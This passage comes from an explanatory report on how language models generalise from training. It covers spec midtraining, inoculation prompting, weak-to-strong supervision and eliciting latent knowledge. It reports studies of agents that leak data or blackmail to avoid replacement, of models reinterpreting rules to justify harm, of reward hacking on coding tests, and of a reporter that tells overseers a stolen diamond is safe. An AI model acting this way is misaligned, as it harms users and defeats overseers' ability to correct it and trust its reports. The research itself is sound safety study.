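The cheese examples still rule out the first lesson, which makes the others more probable. This could explain why models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations showed the intended value more strongly than models trained only on the documents.

A few examples for which the lessons predict different answers would outweigh the documents. Suppose the assistant in one example prefers an expensive American car to a cheap imported one. That answer might have a probability of 0.05 under the affordability lesson, 0.95 under the American lesson and 0.5 under the cheese-only lesson. In the first copy, the probability of the affordability lesson would fall from 80 to 25 per cent after one such example and to 2 per cent after two. Gradient descent doesn't do this calculation,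 so real models may change their behaviour faster or more slowly.

### From cheese to agents

A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes that company's version as its formal framework for model behaviour, and Anthropic calls its equivalent for Claude a constitution. Developers usually teach a spec by fine-tuning a model on conversations that follow it. Li and colleagues suspected that such conversations often fail to convey the principles behind them, because many narrower habits would produce the same answers. Their method, model spec midtraining, has four steps:

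1. Write a spec that gives both the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.
2. Generate a varied collection of documents that discuss the spec.
3. Train the model on those documents as ordinary text, before the fine-tuning that teaches it to follow the spec.
4. Fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec.

The researchers tested the method on agents that manage a company's email. While working, the agent finds out that the company may replace it and that it could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning conversations, by contrast, were each a single question and answer, with no tools and no hidden incentive to do harm.

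Li and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant also reasons about the spec before answering. These are the average rates of harmful action, in per cent:

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoned answers | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this result. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 also needed only about a fortieth as many conversations to match the performance of fine-tuning alone.

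The advantage shrank as the number of conversations grew. Li and colleagues tried between 1,250 and 80,000 conversations. At the upper end, Qwen3 models trained only on reasoned answers did about as well as those also trained on the documents. Both almost never misbehaved, so the test could no longer distinguish them. The documents may be most useful when demonstrations are scarce, but a harder test might still show a difference at the upper end.

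The spec in this experiment specifically covered self-preservation and protecting one's goals, which the agent tests also measure. The result is therefore good evidence that a lesson can carry over from simple conversations to complicated work with tools. It is weaker evidence about situations that the spec's writers did not foresee.

### Does it help to explain the rules?

If documents work by supplying the reason behind an example, a spec that explains its rules should work better than one that only lists them. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the reasons for each, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the second's length.

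Adding either subrules or reasons to the rules reduced harmful actions. Reasons did more to prevent policy misuse, Li and colleagues' term for a model reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20 per cent with rules alone, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons. In Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found little difference in a similar comparison. They trained a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model on five rules, including the same cheese preferences. One version of the training gave no reason for the rules, another said the model's constitution assigned them, and a third used one of the rules, to favour America, to explain the other four. They then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking the rules, which weakened rule-following in all the models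 to a similar degree.

The kind of reason may matter. The third version's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That has little to do with why harm is bad, so it may help a model apply the rule to new cases less than the explanations in Li and colleagues' spec do. But Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each version, so they could also have missed a small benefit.

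### Stories about good and bad AIs

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* appeared in March 2026, two months before the cheese experiment. It used far more text and found almost no benefit from midtraining. The experiments used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The first copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs face a difficult choice and behave well. The second trained on a similar collection in which the AIs behave badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through maths, coding and question-answering problems, with no safety training.

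On multiple-choice questions like those used to create the documents, the copy trained on documents about good AIs did best and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did worst, as expected. But on most of the chat tests, those two copies scored about the same, and on one the copy trained on bad AIs scored higher. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither collection. Average scores on tests of agents did not differ significantly.

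OpenAI hypothesizes that documents of either kind may have made alignment failures more prominent to the model, so that it learned good behaviour more easily in later training. This would explain why even stories about bad AIs seemed to help on some tests.

The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues (agent tests) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | discussions of the model's own spec | stories and articles about AIs making good or bad choices |
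| Amount | 41 million tokens | 340 million tokens |
| Model at the start | already trained to follow instructions | only pretrained |
| Later training | conversations that follow the spec | maths, coding and question answering |
| Tests | agents that face replacement, a subject of the spec | many kinds of chat and agent behaviour |

A shortage of text can't explain the weaker result, because OpenAI used about eight times as much. The starting point is also unlikely to explain it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a co-author explains that the method is meant for models that have only been pretrained, and that the agent tests started from instruction-tuned models to see whether it would also work on finished products.

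Later training is a more promising explanation. Li and colleagues found that documents alone had a much smaller effect than documents followed by matching conversations, and OpenAI's model was never trained on matching conversations. In the Bayesian calculation, the documents raised the probability of the intended value to 0.32, and the cheese examples then raised it to 0.80. Maths problems would barely change this probability, because they are about equally likely whatever values the model has.

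The choice of test probably matters too. The copy trained on good AIs clearly behaved better than the copy trained on bad ones in only one of OpenAI's chat tests, a blackmail scenario from the same earlier study as Li and colleagues' agent tests.

Later training on unrelated data can also remove an initial effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that a model trained on documents about compassion for animals scored 77 per cent on a test of that trait, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage had disappeared after 5,000 unrelated training examples. The original gap is also hard to interpret, because the first model was trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second on about 0.19 million.

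### Conflicting examples and missing examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether training on documents can determine which lesson a model draws from ambiguous examples. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk could follow a charter, which shares out work by rules about qualifications and turn-taking, or hire the cheapest crews to maximise profit. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about one kind of clerk or the other, then on 8,192 assignments where both kinds would make the same choice.

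As with the cheeses, the documents largely determined what the largest model did when the motives later conflicted. It followed the charter 90 per cent of the time after training on the charter documents, and maximised profit 92 per cent of the time after training on the profit documents.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The model trained on charter documents now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although the documents ran to 190 million tokens. The other model made profit-maximising choices 46 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent.

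Bayes' rule predicts a large shift here, although Baines and colleagues found it surprising. The other 98 per cent of the assignments fit both motives, so they gave no evidence about which was right. The examples that did give evidence all pointed the same way, so an ideal learner would also have abandoned the charter. This is a practical problem for developers because a large fine-tuning set is likely to contain some examples that conflict with the spec, and nobody can easily find them all.

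In ordinary chat, the altered model discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that still followed it, so asking the altered model about its motives would not have revealed the change.

Midtraining also had a limited effect on rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Fine-tuning in this experiment covered five of the charter's seven clauses, using examples that clearly favoured the charter. Models learned those five with or without the midtraining documents. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples.

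The effect of the charter documents depended on the method of later training, even when the task stayed the same. In a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning, the documents raised the share of charter choices by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning. When the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew. These results support the view that reinforcement learning contributed to OpenAI's weak results. However, most conditions in the study had only one training run, and developers of leading models may have better training methods.

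### Attempts on leading models

Developers have also tried these methods on models that people use. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) adapted Li and colleagues' approach to Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers tested, for instance, whether the model would confirm a user's delusions over a long conversation or break rules under pressure to perform. Fine-tuning on conversations that showed the desired traits helped on every safety test. Midtraining on documents helped on most, and often added to the effect of the conversations.

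For weeks, the researchers got no positive result from midtraining, and early attempts often damaged the model's abilities. These early models could list the traits when asked about important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. The researchers improved the documents by planning what each would show and why, and by rewriting those that seemed unnatural.

Google DeepMind generated fine-tuning conversations in which the model asked for clarification of unclear requests. Each example was sensible alone, but together they fit the rule "always ask" as well as "ask when the request is unclear". The model learned to ask for clarification even of "What is 1+1?" Mixing in ordinary conversations helped with problems of this sort, presumably because they show what to do when the special behaviour isn't needed.

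Anthropic reported more encouraging results with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026). Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits, so the model had apparently learned a narrow lesson. According to Baines and colleagues, the benefits of the constitution documents could persist through later reinforcement learning.

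The stories seem to have worked better for Anthropic than for OpenAI, but the two companies used different models, documents and tests. Anthropic's researchers still consider the problem unsolved. Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

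### Asking for the unwanted trait

Developers can also keep the examples the same and change the instruction that comes with them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on these answers then used both Spanish and capital letters when answering unrelated questions.

Suppose the training responses are in Spanish and in capitals, but a developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training. The resulting model answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

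The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait likely from the start, so training has less to change. Without the instruction, the model might give a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001, and training pushes hard towards Spanish. With it, the probability might be 0.98, and the push is about 50 times weaker. The capitals are still unlikely, so the model still has to learn them. Gradient starvation works the same way, except that here the developer supplies the easy explanation on purpose.

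Tan and colleagues tested this account by first teaching a small Qwen model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on one of these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it. Wichers and colleagues developed the method independently, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They found that the more strongly a prompt brings out a trait in the original model, the better it tends to keep the model from learning that trait.

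The method also reduces emergent misalignment. When every training example included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer harmful answers on other subjects. The instruction explains the apparent malice in the examples, much as the security-class setting did in Betley and colleagues' original experiment.

### What else the model might learn

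Inoculation creates a new ambiguity. If every training answer follows the same added instruction, the examples also fit the rule "use Spanish and capitals whenever this instruction appears". A model that learned this rule would stop doing both once the instruction was removed. Some of inoculation's apparent success may come from this change of prompt, and the wanted trait may weaken along with the unwanted one. Adding the Spanish instruction during training did weaken the use of capitals in GPT-4.1, but not in a smaller Qwen model.

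The change of prompt between training and use can't fully explain why some instructions reduce misalignment. Tan and colleagues also trained on insecure code with an instruction that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention flawed code. Misalignment remained high, even though the prompt changed just as much.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, list further drawbacks that they and others have found:

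- The unwanted trait can return when a later prompt merely resembles the training instruction, or even negates it.
- The method is unreliable when no prompt can bring out the trait, for example because the model refuses or lacks the skill.
- In reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training answers, the instruction can lead it to try the unwanted behaviour more often.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address the ambiguity directly with what they call stratified inoculation. They need a small set of clean examples that show only the wanted trait. In one setting, they wanted a model to learn French from answers that were almost all in capitals:

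1. Identify the examples that almost certainly lack the unwanted trait. In the main experiments these made up 5 per cent of the data, or 250 examples.
2. Keep the instruction to write in capitals on all other examples, including uncertain ones.
3. Give the clean examples varied prompts instead. Some are neutral, some contain an unrelated fact, and some ask for lowercase or tell the model to ignore the instruction about capitals.
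4. Repeat the clean examples until they make up 25 per cent of training.

The clean examples show that French should appear without the instruction and that capitals should not. They serve the same purpose as the cows on sand in the reweighting methods for classifiers. Across five pairs of traits, when prompts were unrelated to the instruction or only similar to it, the unwanted trait appeared about as rarely as in models trained only on clean data. The wanted trait also survived better than with ordinary inoculation.

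Mistakenly sorting clean examples as contaminated did little harm, but sorting contaminated examples as clean brought the unwanted trait back. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested models of 7 to 24 billion parameters and did not check whether the benefits survive later reinforcement learning. The exact instruction used in training still triggered the unwanted trait. Pairing that instruction with some clean answers weakened this effect but did not remove it.

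Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They train one adapter on data that shows only the unwanted trait, then freeze it and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on the mixed data. Afterward, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training pushes the second less strongly toward it.

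Adapters can help keep a model from learning a trait even when a prompt can't produce that trait. In one test, every training answer was in French but encoded with a cipher that the model could not use on request. Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher. With adapters, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though that training contained no unencoded French.

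Across nine tests, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly and left fewer accidental triggers than inoculation prompting, but it preserved less of the wanted trait. Two variants with adjustable strength kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed unwanted traits less and left more triggers. The averages are too uncertain for Riché and colleagues to say how much better adapters are overall.

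### Can documents replace the instruction?

An instruction has to accompany the examples, so it works only if the developer controls the later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to get the same protection by training a model on documents beforehand. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (here, passing coding tests by cheating) as a way to help developers find flaws. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on coding problems.

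As in Anthropic's experiment on cheating in programming tasks, unprotected models became misaligned in other ways, and an instruction describing cheating as acceptable prevented most of this. The documents made the misalignment worse. Runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for unprotected runs. Yet before the reinforcement learning, the same model had spoken favourably of reward hacking and defended that view in debates.

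Documents did shape the outcome when they introduced a new association. In a second experiment, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, the model justified its ethical judgements by consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone.

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents at this scale can add an association but do not easily override one that pretraining has already established. In Bayesian terms, a model has little prior reason to connect cream cheese with either thrift or patriotism, so a modest number of documents can determine which connection it learns. But pretraining text probably connects cheating with bad character many times, and the documents may have strengthened that connection by discussing the two together so often. Jose and Stastny tested only one model and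 one set of coding problems, and a larger or more specific collection of documents might have worked better.

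## Can a model learn what its trainers meant?

A model can learn what its trainers meant if its inductive bias is close enough to theirs, but training examples alone can't guarantee that it will. Trainers can add documents or instructions that state their intent, but the model has to interpret those too. Philosophers described this problem long before large neural networks existed.

### The sceptical argument

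In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". In an updated version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two rules predict different colors for emeralds that nobody examines before 2030.

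In 1982, Saul Kripke used similar reasoning, which he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein, to ask what a person means by a word. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. By "plus" they might mean addition, or they might mean "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All their past answers fit both meanings, but 68 plus 57 is 125 under addition and 5 under quaddition. Explaining the rule doesn't settle which one they meant, because a sceptic can reinterpret the words in the explanation, such as "count", in the same way.

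Applied to training, the argument has three premises:

1. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule.
2. Any explanation of the intended rule is more finite data, which also has several readings.
3. The learner has nothing else to go on.

The first two are hard to dispute, but the third is false, because every real learner has some inductive bias. Children who learn addition from a few hundred sums don't end up using quaddition.

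### Separating aims from mistakes

A preference for simplicity could rule out quaddition, which takes longer to describe than addition in any ordinary language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity is not enough to infer people's preferences from their behavior. Many methods for inferring rewards assume that people choose well or make only random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones.

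Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p turns R into behaviour, including all the person's biases and errors. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Suppose a chess player in a winning position gives away the queen. At least five pairs would produce exactly the same moves:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the player |
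|---|---|---|
| sensible, with lapses | winning | wants to win and made a mistake |
| makes these moves whatever the reward | none | wants nothing |
| takes the most rewarding move each turn | making exactly these moves | wanted every move, including the blunder |
| takes the least rewarding move each turn | avoiding exactly these moves | wanted none of them |
| the first planner, but acting against its reward | losing | wants to lose and works against that aim |

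The pairs agree in every position, so a learner can't tell them apart by watching more games. Seeing the same person in several environments can reduce other ambiguities about rewards, but it doesn't necessarily reduce this one.

To see whether simplicity helps, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

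1. Running the planner on the reward gives the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn the behaviour into the second, third or fourth pair, so these are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so the fifth pair is about as simple as the first.

This holds even if the player's brain really contains a separate aim and planner, because one can describe the whole program as a planner that ignores its reward.

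The argument assumes that the learner knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so the problem is not caused by a shortage of data. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which the reversals and relabellings are short. "About as simple" allows small differences in complexity. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so if the reversal took three bits, the wish to lose would still be an eighth as probable as the wish to win.

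Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones in the middle of the table. A full account of human error would need a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If that detail took a thousand extra bits, a preference for simplicity would overwhelmingly favor the degenerate pairs.

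People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which nobody could derive from behaviour alone. But the agreement has limits, as in a study they cite where Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

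### Can text supply the missing assumptions?

A language model might pick up people's shared assumptions about wants and motives from text, because people write about these constantly. However, in *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue that text alone can't teach a model any meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the intent it can convey, such as the wish to have a window opened. In their view, these intents concern things outside language, so a system trained only to predict text has no data about them.

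Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded islanders and learns to predict their messages. It can imitate small talk, but when one islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" to a stick. They gave a similar request to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

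One reply is that text contains indirect evidence about meaning. For example, programmers write tests stating that two expressions should have the same value. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much an ideal learner could infer about meaning from such evidence in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always receives the correct answer.

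The learner succeeds if each expression has the same value in every context. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the first string with the same value. For example, it would represent both "2+6" and "5+3" by "8", and so treat them as equal.

If values depend on context, the learner can fail. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a family of short programs, each containing a function that checks whether a number n is less than M. The number n appears in the program, while M is hidden, stays the same throughout, and may be infinite. The learner has to work out when the function's value is the same as "True":

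1. If M is infinite, the function always returns "True", so the answer to every question is "same".
2. The learner has to stop asking eventually. Suppose the largest n it has asked about is 1,000.
3. If M were 1,001, all the answers so far would have been identical.
4. The two cases differ when n is 1,001, so the learner must be wrong in one of them.

This is quaddition again, with M in place of 57. Merrill and colleagues note that the proof would still work if the answers revealed what speakers intended. But the proof requires the learner to be right about infinitely many programs. If n could not exceed a million, the learner could find where the function changes in about 20 questions, each halving the range. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages.

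Later experiments found that models trained only on symbols can represent some of what the symbols describe. In 2022, researchers led by Kenneth Li trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and changing that activity changed which moves it predicted. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Llama 2 models. These results count against the view that predicting text teaches a model only about text. They don't show that a model understands anyone's intent, since a list of Othello moves contains little information about why the players made them.

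*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) concluded that scepticism about what future models could understand "may be premature". Bender and Koller's argument concerns systems trained only to predict text. Most of today's chatbots also learn from images, human ratings or the results of running code, so how they handle requests like the one about the bear can't settle the argument.

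Intent is the more pressing question for trainers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes linguistic meaning, which an expression keeps in every context, from speaker meaning, what someone wants to communicate by using it. In a request to delete "the old file", only the speaker meaning is unclear.

### Can a model do better than its labels?

On a more hopeful view, a pretrained model already represents many of the concepts people use, so training labels only have to point to the right one. Labels with some mistakes could then be good enough. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Behaviour alone can't show which judgements about people's aims are correct, but people also write their judgements down, so a model can learn them.

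In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI by using a small model in place of fallible human trainers:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, including some incorrectly.
3. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.

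They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (best − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the best version 90, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

The students were models from the GPT-4 family, and they nearly always outperformed their supervisors:

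| Task | Share recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | about 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student | rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers (nearly 80%) |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were closer in size | training a series of models of increasing size |
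| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10%, and almost never above 20% | first training the student on the chatbot data without labels |

Larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but they still reproduced some. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language questions, but finding the peak required correct labels.

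Burns and colleagues give two reasons why real human supervision could be harder to learn from than the small-model supervision in their experiments. Their student models had seen plenty of human-level work in pretraining, but a future model's pretraining data may contain no examples of superhuman work. A future model will also have learned a lot about how people think, which could make human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's.

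### What later work has added

Researchers have since proposed several explanations for the students' success. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier theories: the student can represent more than the supervisor, its training limits it more strongly, or its training ends before it absorbs the supervisor's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes that the student and supervisor know different things. A student with 60 per cent accuracy could therefore learn from a supervisor with 70 per cent and reach 75 by combining its own knowledge with the supervisor's.

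Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how useful its labels are. They study student models that can learn only certain patterns in the labels and drop the rest. The student improves on its supervisor if the dropped part was wrong, and does worse if it was right. In one of their examples, the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions are the same in two possible worlds, but training on the labels reduces squared error by 3 in one world and increases it by 1 in the other.

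Correct labels can show which world the student is in, but no amount of unlabelled data can. Li and Cai prove that the number of correct labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. The proofs cover linear learners with a squared loss, so they don't apply directly to fine-tuning a whole language model.

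The largest reported gain is in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They had nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two human researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap on predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 94 per cent on checking maths answers and 47 per cent on checking code.

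Another of the agents' methods estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example, then uses the student's predictions to correct the supervisor's labels. It recovered 78 per cent of the gap in the original setting, but on Claude Sonnet 4 it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not elicit the larger model's predictions well enough.

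The agents also had help that trainers of a superhuman model would lack. They could submit unlimited attempts and see each one scored against correct labels. So although the supervisor's labels trained the student, correct labels guided the choice of method, much as group labels guide the choice of settings in JTT. Anthropic disqualified entries that relied on shortcuts, such as one in which an agent noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the supervisor.

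### When trainers make predictable mistakes

A model that has learned how people think can use that knowledge either to work out what its trainers meant or to predict what they will say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where the two give different answers. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many plans, predicts what the security camera would show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI's predictions must somehow take the tampering into account, even though the video does not show it.

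The developers therefore train a second part of the network, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers, using simple cases that they can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that could result:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer.

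The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. But when a plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Which one fits the training labels better depends on the labellers' mistakes. Suppose 2 per cent of the labels are wrong in the second and third rows below:

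| Labels | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| mistakes at random | 98% | 98% |
| mistakes that depend on what the video shows | 98% | 100% |

If the training labels contain no mistakes, both reporters fit them equally well, and which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias. Random mistakes don't change this, because neither reporter can predict them. But if the mistakes are predictable, training itself favors the simulator, which now has higher held-out accuracy.

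More labels of the same kind would then make the problem worse. On the compression account of simplicity bias, encoding the translator's errors takes about 0.14 bits per label. Even if the simulator took 10,000 more bits to describe than the translator, its total encoding would be shorter after about 71,000 labels. The simulator might also be the simpler rule from the start if the predictor represents the world very differently from people.

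The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to penalise the simulator directly by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The idea is that a simulator would respond only to what people can see. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers vary more but are no more honest.

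Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes is some evidence against the worry. But a small model's mistakes may be unusually hard to copy, and pretraining on human text teaches a model about people's errors as well as their assumptions. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that studies of the method have generally assumed clean data, while real supervisors often have systematic biases. Carefully checked labels for cases that usually fool people would favour the direct translator, as pictures of cows on sand favour the animal rule, but such labels don't exist for questions that nobody can check.

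### Trainers have to decide what they mean

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) shows that researchers often leave the intended rule unclear, although this report has so far treated it as something that trainers know and the model has to find. Bell and Wang read 65 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations. In statistics, the term means a correlation that isn't causal, but they found that machine-learning researchers more often judge a correlation by what it does in practice, on four different grounds.

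The grounds can conflict, as they do for the network that predicts BRAF mutations in bowel cancer from visible signs of MSI:

| Ground | A model should use only correlations that... | Is it a fault to rely on signs of MSI? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | yes if the task is to detect the mutation itself, no if it is to choose patients for genetic testing |
| Generalizability | hold on new data | only where BRAF mutations and MSI occur together less often than in training |
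| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | perhaps not, since a pathologist who knew of the link could use it too |
| Harmfulness | cause no social or ethical harm | yes if the network replaces the genetic test, because patients with the mutation but without MSI could miss out on treatment |

Applying any of the four grounds requires further choices. No correlation holds in every possible setting, so someone has to decide which settings matter. Human perception varies between cultures, and many developers want a medical system to outperform doctors rather than copy them. Even relevance depends on the labels available. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet photograph of a person posing proudly with a fish. The photograph's only label is "tench", the name of the fish. That label makes the person irrelevant background, though the person may well be why someone took the picture.

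Better methods could help a model find a rule its trainers have in mind. But if a hospital has not decided whether its model should detect the mutation or choose patients for testing, the model has no single intended rule to learn.
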